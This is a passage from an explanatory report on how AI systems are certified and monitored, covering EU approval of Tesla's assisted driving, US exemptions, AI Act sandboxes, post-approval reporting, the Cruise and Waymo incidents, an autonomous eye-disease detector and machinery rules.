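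Tesla had argued that the car might misread a speed limit, and that driving strictly at the limit could disrupt traffic. RDW approved a cut in the margin to 10% in November, as *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports. Germany had made a 10% margin a condition of its support. The figure looks more like a political compromise than a test result, since a car that mistakes an 80 km/h sign for 50 would still be limited to 55 km/h until the driver intervened.

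Finland's transport agency, Traficom, had a more basic concern about whether drivers can really take back control. It praised many of the system's decisions, but noted that a driver must first move their hands to a wheel that may already be turning. If this takes an extra half-second, a car at 100 km/h travels another 14 metres. Traficom also asked how the system would cope with slippery roads and overtaking on bends. The agency had recognised the Dutch approval by 12 November (Vimal, 2026, *Finland approves Tesla driver assistance system*).

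Recognition raises the question of who monitors the cars abroad. ETSC (2026) reports that when a Swiss representative asked this at a meeting on 1 July, RDW replied that it would contact the authorities of the country concerned to discuss the situation. ETSC wants independent investigations like those after aviation accidents, because a software fault in one car is present in every car that runs the same version.

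### The vote

The member states had not voted by 5 December 2026. Traficom had expected a vote in October, and The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reported on 25 November that the committee's meeting had moved to 15 December.

Approval looks more likely than it did in the summer. Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* reports that twelve states, most recently Italy, have recognised the Dutch approval. Germany announced conditional support in October. France, which had been among the strongest critics, said on 4 December that it would vote in favour, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). Italy, Germany and France have nearly half of the EU's population, so their votes matter far more to the 65% threshold than those of the small states that recognised the approval first.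 But Jakobi also describes a letter in which the Commission says that everyone involved still considers technical changes necessary.

The process has already led Tesla to rename the system Tesla Assisted Driving, tighten its monitoring of drivers, and require hands on the wheel above 130 km/h. Review by many countries therefore provided scrutiny that a single authority had not, but only after tens of thousands of customers had started using the system. A cap on numbers during the provisional period would have let the other states raise the same objections while exposing fewer people to the risk.

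### Exemptions in the United States

An American company needs an exemption only if its vehicle does not meet a federal safety standard, for instance because it has no brake pedal. The company can then apply for a general exemption, usually called a Part 555 exemption after the regulation that sets out the procedure.

NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) lists the four possible grounds:

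- Compliance would cause substantial economic hardship to a maker that has tried in good faith to comply.
- The exemption would help develop or test a new safety feature that is at least as safe as the standard.
- It would help develop or test a low-emission vehicle without unreasonably lowering its safety.
- Compliance would prevent the maker from selling a vehicle that is at least as safe overall as vehicles that comply.

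The last ground lets a manufacturer offset a lost protection with a safety gain elsewhere, which Article 39 does not clearly allow. The taxi maker, for example, might argue that fewer crashes make up for the small protection lost by removing the brake pedal. A new vehicle lacks the crash evidence needed to support that argument, so the argument is easier to make when the missing part no longer has a purpose. Nuro's small delivery vehicle carried no people who needed to see out, and in 2020 NHTSA exempted it from rules on mirrors and windscreens.

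NHTSA must publish each application, invite comments and find that an exemption would be in the public interest. By statute, exemptions on the last three grounds last up to two years and cover up to 2,500 vehicles a year, enough for the fleet of 500. Reviews used to be slow, partly because the agency had to ask applicants for missing information and partly because it tried to write one set of conditions for a vehicle's whole life.

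In July 2026 NHTSA sought comments on interim guidance that explains what information applicants should supply. The agency now also sets conditions through an "operational authorization", issued alongside the exemption. It bases the authorization on what the vehicle can currently do, and can replace it later. The taxis might start in one district at 40 km/h, then be allowed to operate across the whole city at 60 km/h once the company has shown good results.

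This suits software that changes every month, and NHTSA can respond quickly to a problem. But the public comments on the first application, when the service may be small and slow, and NHTSA describes no comment stage for later authorisations. Raising the speed from 40 to 60 km/h more than doubles the energy of a crash, so authorising that increase may matter more than the original decision.

NHTSA also grants special exemptions for purposes such as research and demonstrations, but these do not permit commercial deployment. From 2016 to 2025 it issued them for more than 460 imported automated vehicles, and since April 2025 it has accepted applications for American-built ones. The exempted projects are small and each has its own conditions, so the arrangement is close to a sandbox.

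### How a sandbox works under the EU AI Act

Britain's financial regulator opened the first well-known regulatory sandbox in 2016, for new financial products. The EU's AI Act extends the method to AI systems in general. Article 57 requires each member state to have at least one AI sandbox, alone or jointly with other states. The original deadline was 2 August 2026, but amendments that EU legislators agreed on in May 2026 moved it to 2 August 2027.

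The vehicle rules largely replace the Act for cars, so the taxi's driving system could not enter one of these sandboxes unless the EU first wrote the Act's requirements into vehicle law. The company could apply with other software, such as a program that ranks applicants for jobs as remote assistants. The Act treats recruitment as a high-risk use.

Under Article 58, the authority must choose participants by transparent and fair criteria and answer applications within three months. Small companies normally pay nothing to take part. The company and the authority then agree on a plan covering what they will test, for how long and under what safeguards. For the recruitment program, the plan might be to rank 2,000 past applications, compare the results for men and women, and not use the program for real hiring decisions until any differences are explained.

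During the trial the authority advises the company and watches for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It can suspend the trial if the company cannot reduce a serious risk. Article 59 also lets participants reuse personal data collected for another purpose, but only to develop systems that serve a substantial public interest in fields such as health or transport safety. They must isolate the data and delete them afterwards.

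The company remains liable for any harm it causes to others, but the authority may not fine it for breaking the Act if it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. This division is sensible because people whom the program harms can still claim compensation, and the company can disclose a problem without inviting a penalty.

At the end of a sandbox, the authority writes an exit report on the activities, results and lessons. Assessors and market inspectors must count the report in the company's favour, which may shorten a later conformity assessment. The report is not a certificate and does not replace that assessment.

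Article 60 covers real-world tests outside a sandbox, for uses that the Act lists as high-risk. A company running such a test gets less help and less protection than it would in a sandbox.

| | Sandbox | Real-world test outside a sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Authority selects applicants and agrees a plan with them | Company submits a plan; 30 days' silence counts as approval unless national law requires an explicit answer |
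| Length | Depends on the project | Up to six months, with one extension of six months |
| Supervision | Regular guidance, with power to suspend | Incident reports and possible unannounced inspections |
| Liability for harm | Company | Company |
| Fines under the Act | None if the company follows the plan and guidance in good faith | No special protection |
| Result | Exit report, and written proof on request | The company's own test results |

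People who take part in an Article 60 test must normally give informed consent, and the company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The second condition suits software that ranks job applications, but a company can't meet it once a self-driving car has hit someone. This is a good reason for road trials to have their own rules.

### The AI Airlock

Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, launched a sandbox called the AI Airlock in 2024 for AI products that count as medical devices. The pilot used real products to study problems that existing device rules handle badly. One product drafted the summary of a radiology report, and another used medical guidelines to answer clinicians' questions. A third predicted which patients with chronic lung disease were likely to get worse, and a fourth monitored other AI tools in hospitals.

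The published findings mostly concern methods of assessment. The pilot examined how to detect "hallucinations" in generated text, meaning statements that the source does not support. A single accuracy score is a poor guide, because leaving out a suspected tumour is far worse than an awkward phrase, so clinicians need to help define and grade the errors. Drawing answers from approved guidelines reduced mistakes but did not remove the need to check for them. The work on explanations found that technical detail about a prediction does not necessarily help a clinician decide whether to trust it. Makers and hospitals also need to agree who monitors for a fall in performance, since the hospital has the patients' data and the maker understands the model.

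Taking part did not give any product approval to go on sale. Seven more products entered a second phase in autumn 2025. The regulator also benefits, because it can use the findings in guidance for every maker. Spain has similarly used what it learned from 12 systems in its early AI sandbox to write public guides on complying with the AI Act.

### What a trial can establish

A sandbox is better at finding faults than at proving they are rare. Suppose the taxi company runs 20 cars with safety drivers for a year, under a road-testing permit that works like a sandbox, and the cars cover 2 million km without an injury crash. Like the 1.8 million km in RDW's data, this is too little to show that the taxis are as safe as human drivers. The safety drivers may also have prevented crashes.

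Their interventions are more informative. If they took over 400 times, engineers could replay each case in the simulator without the intervention. Suppose 10 of the replays end in a collision, a rate of 5 per million km. If most of those collisions happen at tram crossings, the company knows what to fix and the authority knows what to ask the next applicant about. This evidence would still not justify approving 500 cars with nobody inside.

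### Evidence on outcomes and favouritism

The best evidence on sandboxes comes from finance, and most of it concerns companies' success. In a 2020 study for the Bank for International Settlements, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues compared companies that entered the British financial sandbox with similar ones that had not. Those that entered raised about 15% more capital over the following two years. The study used the fact that companies joined in successive groups, which makes it more convincing than a comparison with rejected applicants, who may have had worse ideas. But the amount of capital raised does not measure consumer safety, and there is little evidence on whether products from sandboxes cause less harm than others.

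The same result supports the charge of favouritism. If admission attracts investors, a regulator that admits one company and not its rival affects competition, even if it treats both fairly. Places are limited, and in the first two rounds of the British financial sandbox the regulator accepted 50 of 146 applications. Some of the admitted companies' advantage with investors may come from better products or lower legal uncertainty, which are legitimate benefits, and some from investors mistaking admission for official endorsement. The study cannot fully separate these causes. It also does not show that regulators chose their friends, and direct evidence of such bias is scarce.

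Critics such as the legal scholars Brian Knight and Trace Mitchell argued in 2020 that relaxing rules for a few selected companies can give them a regulatory privilege. Publishing the selection criteria helps, as does banning companies from advertising their participation as approval. Sharing the trial's findings would probably help more, because competitors that weren't selected could also benefit. The AI Act is weak on this point, since an exit report becomes public only if both the company and the authority agree.

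## After approval: monitoring, software changes and withdrawal

The authority's approval in March covers the software in the taxis at that time and rests on predictions about how the cars will behave in the city. By September, the company has released six more versions, the city has moved a tram stop, and the fleet has driven 25 million km. Some of the predictions will prove wrong. The authority therefore needs data from the road, a way to decide which updates it must examine before release, and the power to restrict or stop the service.

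### What the maker has to report

Sidley explains that the UN rules require the maker to monitor its cars, investigate safety-relevant occurrences, report them to the authorities and revise its hazard analysis in response. The draft of January 2026 distinguished "significant" from "critical" occurrences. According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, its thresholds included an injury that needs medical attention and damage that leaves a vehicle needing a tow. Driving outside the operating conditions probably matters too, since the people drafting the official guidance have worked on ways to measure it, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If snow is outside those conditions, the maker might have to report a taxi that kept driving in it, even if the taxi hit nothing.

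Reports come in two forms, a short-term report on a particular occurrence and a periodic report on the whole fleet. Under the existing EU scheme, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) gives a maker one month to report an occurrence that it needs to remedy, and requires a periodic report every year. The short-term report goes to the approval authority, the authorities that inspect products on the market, and the Commission. A month is a long time when every car has the same fault, because the taxi fleet covers more than 4 million km in that time. American rules set a shorter deadline for severe crashes. Since June 2025, NHTSA has required a report within five days if, for example, someone dies or a driverless car hits a pedestrian.

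An authority that receives a worrying report can ask for more data, audit the safety management system again, require a remedy or withdraw the approval. Countries that recognised another country's approval have weaker powers. Under the 1958 agreement, if Japan finds that taxis approved in the Netherlands do not conform, it notifies the Dutch authority, which must ensure the maker corrects the problem. Japan may ban their sale and use in the meantime. The agreement was written with faulty parts in mind, such as headlamps that differ from the approved sample. But a taxi can match its approved design and still be dangerous. In that case, Japan would have to argue that the design itself fails the regulation's safety requirements.

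The carmakers object that the thresholds would require reports of trivial events, such as a passenger buying a bandage at a pharmacy or a car needing a tow only because of minor sensor damage. They want UN reporting to match what American law already requires. The burden looks manageable for injuries, since the taxi company would report about one injury crash a week at the human rate assumed earlier of one per million km.

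Their concern about lawsuits is more serious. The Alliance points out that American courts let people who sue a company see many of its internal documents, so candid reports about occurrences could become evidence against the maker. This gives engineers a reason to write less down. American law partly addresses this problem for aviation and other transport accidents by barring the use of federal investigators' reports as evidence in claims for damages. A similar rule could protect a maker's safety analysis without hiding the facts of the crash.

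A maker also has to notice an occurrence before it can report it. Ordinary crash recorders typically save their data when a car's speed changes by 8 km/h within 0.15 seconds. If a two-tonne taxi hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 40 km/h, the impact slows the taxi by only about 1.4 km/h. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Netherlands has proposed that a new UN group, due to first meet on 30 November 2026, examine more sensitive triggers and recorders that survive a fire. British officials have also asked what a maker should report after a car brings itself to a safe stop.

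According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), official guidance on these matters may be adopted in March 2027, about two months after Regulation 185 could take effect.

### Indicators tied to the safety case

A safety performance indicator measures whether a particular claim in the safety case still holds. It can give an earlier warning than crash reports, which arrive after someone has been hurt. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) explains that UL 4600 requires makers to use these indicators to look systematically for violations of their claims. The taxi maker might use the three indicators below. The last column shows how many events would trigger an investigation.

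| Claim | Indicator | Most events expected per month if the claim holds | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| At night, the detector misses at most 1 pedestrian in 100,000 | People the laser scanner registered and the camera's detector did not | 0.15 | 2 |
| The car makes at most one needless emergency stop per 100,000 km | Emergency stops with nothing ahead | 42 | 60 |
| Remote assistants get at most 1 answer in 1,000 wrong | Wrong answers in a random sample of 5,000 | 5 | 12 |

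If the claims hold, each alarm would go off by chance in at most about one month in a hundred, so a company with a hundred such indicators could expect up to one false alarm a month. That is manageable if someone has the time and authority to investigate each one. If false alarms are much more common, staff will learn to ignore the alarms.

These indicators differ from the checks a car makes on itself. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026) describes Zoox's "robot monitor", which keeps an overall assessment of a vehicle's hardware and software. Such a check can stop a car within seconds if a sensor fails. But if the detector wrongly reports an empty road with high confidence, the car may have nothing to react to, and only a later comparison with other data reveals the mistake.

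Crashes and injuries are lagging indicators because they measure harm that has already happened. Leading indicators measure precursors to harm, such as near misses. The European Commission's October 2026 analysis, described earlier, tested two possible leading indicators, following distance and time to collision, on recordings of human drivers. Following distance separated crashes from normal driving slightly better.

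A warning that scores a crash higher than normal driving 88% of the time, as following distance did, would typically catch 80% of crashes and wrongly flag 20% of normal driving. If the taxi company applied this warning to each of the 4.2 million km its fleet drives in a month, it would get about 840,000 flags and perhaps four injury crashes. The company could not investigate every flag, but the share of kilometres flagged would still be informative. If that share rose from 20% to 22% in the week after an update, with similar traffic and weather, the company would know almost at once that the cars were following others more closely. The Commission plans to extend the analysis to more datasets and to data from the field, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

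### Which software changes need new approval

UN Regulation 156, which dates from 2021, covers software updates. The EU has applied it to all new cars since July 2024. Manufacturers need a certificate, valid for up to three years, showing that their software update management system includes procedures for developing, checking and delivering updates safely.

For each update, the maker works out which systems are affected and whether the update changes anything that an authority approved, adds or removes a function, or otherwise affects the safe operation of the car, and records its reasons. If the change could affect an approval, the maker goes to the authority, which may confirm that the approval still applies, extend it after further tests or require a new one. The approved software has an identification number that an inspector can read from the car and that changes when the approval changes.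 The car must protect updates from tampering and return to the previous version or a safe state if an installation fails. The UN working party adopted amendments to the provisions on software identification and updates in September 2026.

Applied to the taxis, the sorting might look like this.

| Update | What it affects | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| New design for the passenger's screen | Nothing in the driving system | Maker records its decision and releases the update |
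| Retrained pedestrian detector, with the same cameras and streets | Evidence for several claims | Authority reviews new test results and may extend the approval |
| Thermal camera and software to use it | Hardware, detector and analysis of failures | Extension with new track tests |
| Permission to drive in snow | Operating conditions and most of the safety case | Full assessment of the new conditions |

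The maker is the first to classify its own changes, which creates a temptation to call them minor. Boeing's enlargement of MCAS shows how dangerous it can be to change a system without revising its hazard assessment. An authority can reduce the risk by regularly examining a sample of the updates that the maker decided not to submit.

Small changes can also add up. If ten updates each delay the car's reaction by 0.05 seconds, none looks important, but together they add half a second. At 60 km/h that uses up 8.3 of the 14 metres the taxi had to spare in the earlier night-time example. The maker should therefore compare each release with the version the authority approved, as well as with the previous release.

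### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can authorise some changes to an AI product in advance. Under a 2022 law, a maker can submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make the changes it describes without a new application. The device must keep its intended use, and a change outside the plan may need a new application.

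The FDA's guidance of December 2024 divides a plan into three parts. The maker first describes the specific changes it intends to make. It then gives a protocol for each change, covering the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and how the update will reach users. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might interact.

A plan for the taxis' pedestrian detector could allow the company to retrain the network on new night-time images while the cameras, the streets and the speed limit stay the same. A new version would have to pass these tests:

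- no missed pedestrians in 300,000 night-time encounters that the developers have not used before;
- no more misses than the current version among children, wheelchair users and people in dark clothing;
- no increase in needless emergency stops.

The protocol needs a rule about repeated attempts. A detector that misses 1 pedestrian in 100,000 has only a 5% chance of getting through 300,000 encounters without a miss. But if the company tests twelve equally good versions and submits whichever one passes, the chance that at least one passes is about 46%, assuming the results are independent. The company should therefore have to report every attempt and use fresh test data after a failure.

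A plan approved in advance reduces paperwork, but the main constraint is collecting fresh data as evidence. If each taxi meets one pedestrian in its path per night, the fleet takes about 20 months to record 300,000 encounters. Monthly retraining would therefore need far more data from other sources, such as test drives or a validated simulator.

After the tests, the company would release the new detector in stages. If it starts with 25 cars for two weeks, they would drive about 96,000 km and would normally make about one needless emergency stop. If the new version tripled that rate, the company would expect three stops, which could easily be chance. With 100 cars for four weeks, it would expect about 8 stops at the old rate and 23 at the tripled one, a large enough difference to tell the two rates apart. The small release is still worth doing first because it would reveal an obvious fault,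 such as braking for every lamp post.

Plans of this kind would also suit vehicle authorities. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation wants makers to be allowed to adjust their operating conditions step by step without full recertification, and a plan could specify what evidence a maker needs to add each new district. For safety-critical parts, a plan also seems better than the Dutch proposal to rely on an AI management system. With a plan, the authority sees the pass marks for a particular product before it gives up the right to review each change.

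### Cruise, October 2023

Monitoring after approval depends on the maker giving the authorities a full account. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company owned mainly by General Motors (GM). The taxi braked but hit her and stopped. It then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h. She survived with serious injuries.

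Pulling over after a minor crash is usually sensible because it clears the lane. Here the manoeuvre was safe only if the car had correctly located the person, and it had not. A claim such as "the car does not move after a collision until it has established that nobody is underneath" would have led engineers to test this situation.

Cruise met officials the next day. According to a review by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm the company hired, more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. Staff intended to show the full video and let officials draw their own conclusions. Connection problems seem to have interrupted it in some meetings, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. California's motor vehicle department maintained that it had seen only the part up to the first stop. It learned of the rest from another agency. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging.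 The law firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, and did not find that staff intended to deceive officials in the meetings.

On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment because it considered the cars unsafe and the company's account misleading. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide.

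In November Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would stay still after crashes of this kind. It estimated that, without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. For the fleet of 500 taxis, this would mean between three a year and one every three years. Few pre-launch test programmes would drive far enough to encounter such an event by chance.

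Cruise later agreed to pay $112,500 to settle with California's utilities commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA over its incomplete reports, and a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. NHTSA also required Cruise to report on its mileage, software updates and traffic violations. The payments total about $2.1 million, which is trivial compared with the more than $10 billion GM had spent on the company. The suspension did far more damage. Cruise's chief executive resigned within a month, and GM stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024.

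### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In September 2025 a video showed a Waymo car driving around one in Atlanta, and NHTSA opened an investigation the following month. Cameras on school buses in Austin then provided much better data. Over about three months, the school district counted the 19 illegal passes mentioned earlier, including one shortly after a child had crossed in front of the car.

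The ordinary reporting system was poorly suited to finding this fault, because NHTSA's standing order covers crashes and nobody had crashed. Ahsan, Al Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification*, found no state reporting duty specific to automated vehicles in Georgia, where the first video came from. Even crash counts cannot support comparisons between systems without data on how much each system drove and in what conditions, according to *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026). The school bus count has the same problem, since nineteen passes might be 1% of Waymo's encounters with stopped buses or 20%, and these rates would call for quite different responses.

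Waymo updated its software by 17 November, but the school district reported five more passes that month after the company had told it about the changes. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads around schools at the start and end of the school day. Waymo did not agree, and in December it filed the recall. A software recall is a formal admission of a safety defect with a free remedy, and owners do not have to return anything. In this case the cars had already received the update.

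Even after the fix, a Waymo car passed another stopped bus in the January 2026 incident described earlier. The cause was a remote assistant's mistake rather than a fault in the car's software, but the dangerous behaviour was the same. The fix might have supported a claim that the software recognises stopped buses. But the claim that matters for a child's safety is that the car stays stopped until the stop arm folds away, whether the software or a person makes the decision.

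The company could easily design an indicator for that claim by recording every encounter with a stopped school bus and counting how often the car passed illegally. At the earlier rate of about 1.5 illegal passes a week in Austin, there would be only a 5% chance of two school weeks without one. Two such weeks would be decent evidence of an improvement, though not that the fault was gone.

An authority could narrow the operating conditions while it waited for that evidence. If the 500 taxis stayed away from school bus routes for two hours on each of 180 school days, the restriction would apply for about 4% of the year. This would be a small burden on the company, and the authority could impose it early, when the evidence is too weak to justify withdrawing the approval.

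## Certifying AI applications with a defined use

Many AI applications have one stated use, such as reading an eye scan or ranking job applicants. The methods for certifying vehicles and aircraft suit some of these products much better than others, depending on four conditions.

### The four conditions

- The version is fixed. The product in use is the one the assessor examined, or the maker can state exactly what has changed.
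- The use is bounded. The maker can state who will use the product, on what inputs and for what purpose, much as operating conditions do for a taxi.
- The hazards can be listed. Engineers can write down most of the ways the product could cause harm before it does so.
- Exposure can be measured. The maker can count how often the product meets a situation in which it could do harm, and how often it fails.

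Safety cases in aviation and nuclear engineering rely on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known failure modes, according to Lee and colleagues. Measurable exposure matters for the statistics, because nobody can apply the 3/n rule without knowing n.

Driverless taxis only roughly meet the conditions. Their software changes every month, and no list covers everything that can happen in a street. But an authority can identify the software, restrict its use to one city and count the kilometres driven.

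### An eye-disease detector that meets them

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that detects diabetic retinopathy without a doctor checking the result. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI the agency had authorised in any field of medicine. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. It is the main cause of blindness among working-age Americans, and fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as doctors recommend.

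The program had a narrow use. It read images from one model of camera and gave one of two results: refer the patient to an eye specialist, or screen again in 12 months (American Academy of Ophthalmology, 2018). It was only for adults with diabetes who had not previously been diagnosed with retinopathy.

The evidence came from a trial of 900 patients at ten primary care sites, described in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). The company locked the software before the trial and discussed the thresholds with the FDA in advance. Existing clinic staff took the pictures after four hours of training. Specialists at an independent centre graded separate, more detailed images of the same eyes.

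| Measure | Threshold | Result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: share of patients with the disease whom the program detected | 85% | 87.2% (81.8–91.2%) |
| Specificity: share of patients without it whom the program cleared | 82.5% | 90.7% (88.3–92.7%) |

If a clinic screens 1,000 patients and 100 have the disease, at these rates the program misses about 13 of them and refers about 84 healthy people. The needless referrals waste time, but a specialist sees those patients before any treatment. The misses are more serious, although the program detected all 16 patients in the trial who had the most advanced form.

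The sensitivity result is less certain than the specificity result. The best estimate of sensitivity beat the threshold, but the data are also consistent with a true sensitivity of 82%. The analysis covered 819 patients, and 40 of the patients it left out had no specialist grading. If the program had been wrong about all 40, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, which is below the threshold but still high enough to rule out a lower level the researchers had defined beforehand as inferior.

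Only 198 of the patients had the disease, whereas the taxi maker needed 300,000 encounters for its pedestrian detector. The difference comes from the acceptance criterion. The trial allowed the program to miss 15% of cases, because the disease usually progresses slowly and the patient should return in a year. The program could also be compared with ophthalmologists, who in earlier studies had examined eyes directly and found between 33% and 73% of cases by the same standard.

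The trial also showed why tests must match the conditions of use. An almost identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset, ten points higher than in the clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the gap partly to better reference images in the trial and partly to pictures taken by ordinary staff. (Abràmoff founded the company that makes the program, so the outside grading and the thresholds set beforehand matter all the more.)

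Certification for a defined use leaves out some harms. The program was not designed to detect glaucoma, and it did not flag 6 of the 11 patients whose optic nerves showed a possible sign of it. A patient who gets a negative result may think their eyes are healthy, so the clinic has to explain what the test covers.

### How such products reach the market now

IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, was authorised through a route for new kinds of device with low to moderate risk. Its authorisation created a product category with its own requirements, including clinical test data and training for users. Later makers can usually obtain clearance by meeting those requirements and showing substantial equivalence to a product already on sale. Retinal Physician's *FDA Clears AI Device for Portable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* describes one such product, which works with a handheld camera. Its sensitivity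 was 92% to 93% in two trials, but IDx-DR was tested on different patients, so this does not prove that the later product is better.

After clearance, a maker must tell the FDA within 30 days of learning that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The limit is five working days if the maker must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. A significant change to the device needs a new clearance unless a change control plan already covers it.

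This reporting works poorly for missed diagnoses. If the program wrongly clears a patient, they may lose their sight over several years without anyone connecting the loss to the screening. The maker could find such errors earlier by having specialists review a random sample of negative results. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in actual use, which suggests that it also saw a gap.

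### The EU AI Act's procedure

The AI Act sets out a procedure for systems it classifies as high-risk, such as the recruitment program mentioned earlier, which ranks applicants for jobs as remote assistants.

The maker first determines whether the system is high-risk. It is if its use is on a list that includes recruitment, credit scoring and exam marking. It is also high-risk if it is a product that needs outside assessment under certain EU laws, as many medical devices do, or a safety component of such a product. The 2026 amendments exclude components that serve only convenience or efficiency, unless their failure would endanger health or safety. The maker of a system with a listed use can also avoid this classification by documenting why the system poses no significant risk. That exception does not cover systems that profile people, such as the recruitment program.

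Next the maker sets up a quality management system, with procedures for design, testing, data, risk management and incident reports. It also compiles a technical file that describes the program's purpose, version, training data, test results, known risks and arrangements for human oversight. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure, so the maker chooses the acceptance criterion, as it does under the UN vehicle rules.

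The maker then carries out the conformity assessment. For recruitment and most other listed uses, it checks its own quality system and technical file, with no outside assessor. The maker of a biometric system, such as facial recognition, can do the same only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise it needs a notified body, the Act's term for an outside assessor. For medical devices and other regulated products, the AI requirements become part of the assessment that product law already requires.

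If the program passes, the maker signs a declaration of conformity, registers the program in an EU database and applies the CE mark. For a recruitment program, the mark proves only that the maker has declared conformity and accepted legal responsibility. This process is closer to American self-certification of cars than to type approval. For a medical device that a notified body has examined, the mark is stronger evidence of conformity.

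Finally, the maker monitors the program in use. It must report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most serious ones sooner. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes that the maker planned and documented in the original assessment do not.

The recruitment program can meet the conditions of a fixed version and a bounded use. Its main hazards, such as ranking women lower than equally qualified men, are well known. Its failures are difficult to count because the company sees how the people it hires perform but never learns how those it rejected would have done. The company can compare selection rates between groups, which may reveal discrimination, but it cannot measure how many good applicants the program turned away.

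### New dates and missing standards

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Its stated reasons include delays to standards and to the national authorities that will supervise the rules.

The Commission asked the European standards bodies for the standards in May 2023. They missed a deadline in April 2025 and an extended one that August, according to European Parliament Research's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). One standard, EN 18286, is now ready. It covers the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI systems, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU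 AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October.

A maker that follows EN 18286 can therefore presume that its quality system complies with the requirements the standard covers. It cannot yet rely on a similar presumption for accuracy, data or human oversight. Most of the missing standards concern the product rather than the organisation, and the product is where makers and assessors most need agreed methods.

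*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only bought time. This is somewhat too harsh, because the amendments also narrow the definition of a safety component and change how the law treats machinery. But the criticism is fair for the recruitment program, whose maker will face nearly the same duties sixteen months later.

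The delay may also give the maker of an old, flawed program a reason to postpone major improvements. If the maker lawfully sells the first copy before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling that design outside the high-risk rules until it makes a significant change. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not they change.

Who writes the standards also matters, because they will spell out what words such as "appropriate" mean in practice. On 27 November the European Ombudsman called for more openness in how the standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

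Assessors are also still preparing. Those already designated under product laws, such as the medical devices law, may assess AI under certain conditions but must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The amendments list the types of AI for which an assessor can be designated, with separate codes for images, text, generative AI and emerging technologies such as agents. This should make it harder for a firm that has experience only with medical images to assess an agent.

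### Machines with safety functions that learn

A factory robot might use a camera system trained with machine learning to stop its arm when a hand comes near. From 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour", as well as machines that contain such systems.

Locherer and colleagues describe three routes to certification. A notified body can examine a sample of the design, and the maker then ensures that production matches it. The body can instead approve and supervise the maker's full quality system, or examine each machine. Examining one sample suits a robot made in the thousands, while examining each machine suits a single machine built for one factory.

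Under the regulation, the machine also may not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and it may not alter its own settings or rules, even while learning, if this could create a hazard. The maker must enable data on safety-related decisions to be recorded after sale, and it must be possible to correct the machine at any time. These provisions limit the machine to a defined use and come close to requiring that the parts of the system that keep people safe stay fixed.

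Locherer and colleagues point out that neither this regulation nor the AI Act defines "self-evolving". The term might cover any network that learned from data, or only one that continues to learn in the factory. On the narrower reading, a maker could freeze its hand detector before sale and argue that compulsory outside assessment does not apply. On the wider reading, many more products need a notified body, and there may be too few of these bodies. Freezing the detector would make it easier to assess, but the detector could still fail to recognise a hand in a dark glove.

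The July amendments took machinery out of the AI Act's ordinary procedure. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that this avoids overlapping technical obligations. The Commission must instead write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Makers will therefore have to use an outside assessor for about eighteen months before the detailed AI requirements exist.

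General-purpose robots fit these rules less well. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, argue that high autonomy and continuous learning strain existing safety-testing methods, and recommend mandatory testing and certification. One of their examples is a household robot that puts a full glass of milk on a tilted table. An engineer can define where a factory arm may move, but could hardly list every place where a household robot should not put each object.

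### ISO/IEC 42001: a certificate for the organisation

ISO/IEC 42001, the voluntary management-system standard for AI, dates from 2023. A company that wants a certificate defines which of its activities the management system covers, assesses risks and effects on people, and chooses controls from a list, explaining why any it leaves out do not apply. An outside certification body audits the management system. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a check every year.

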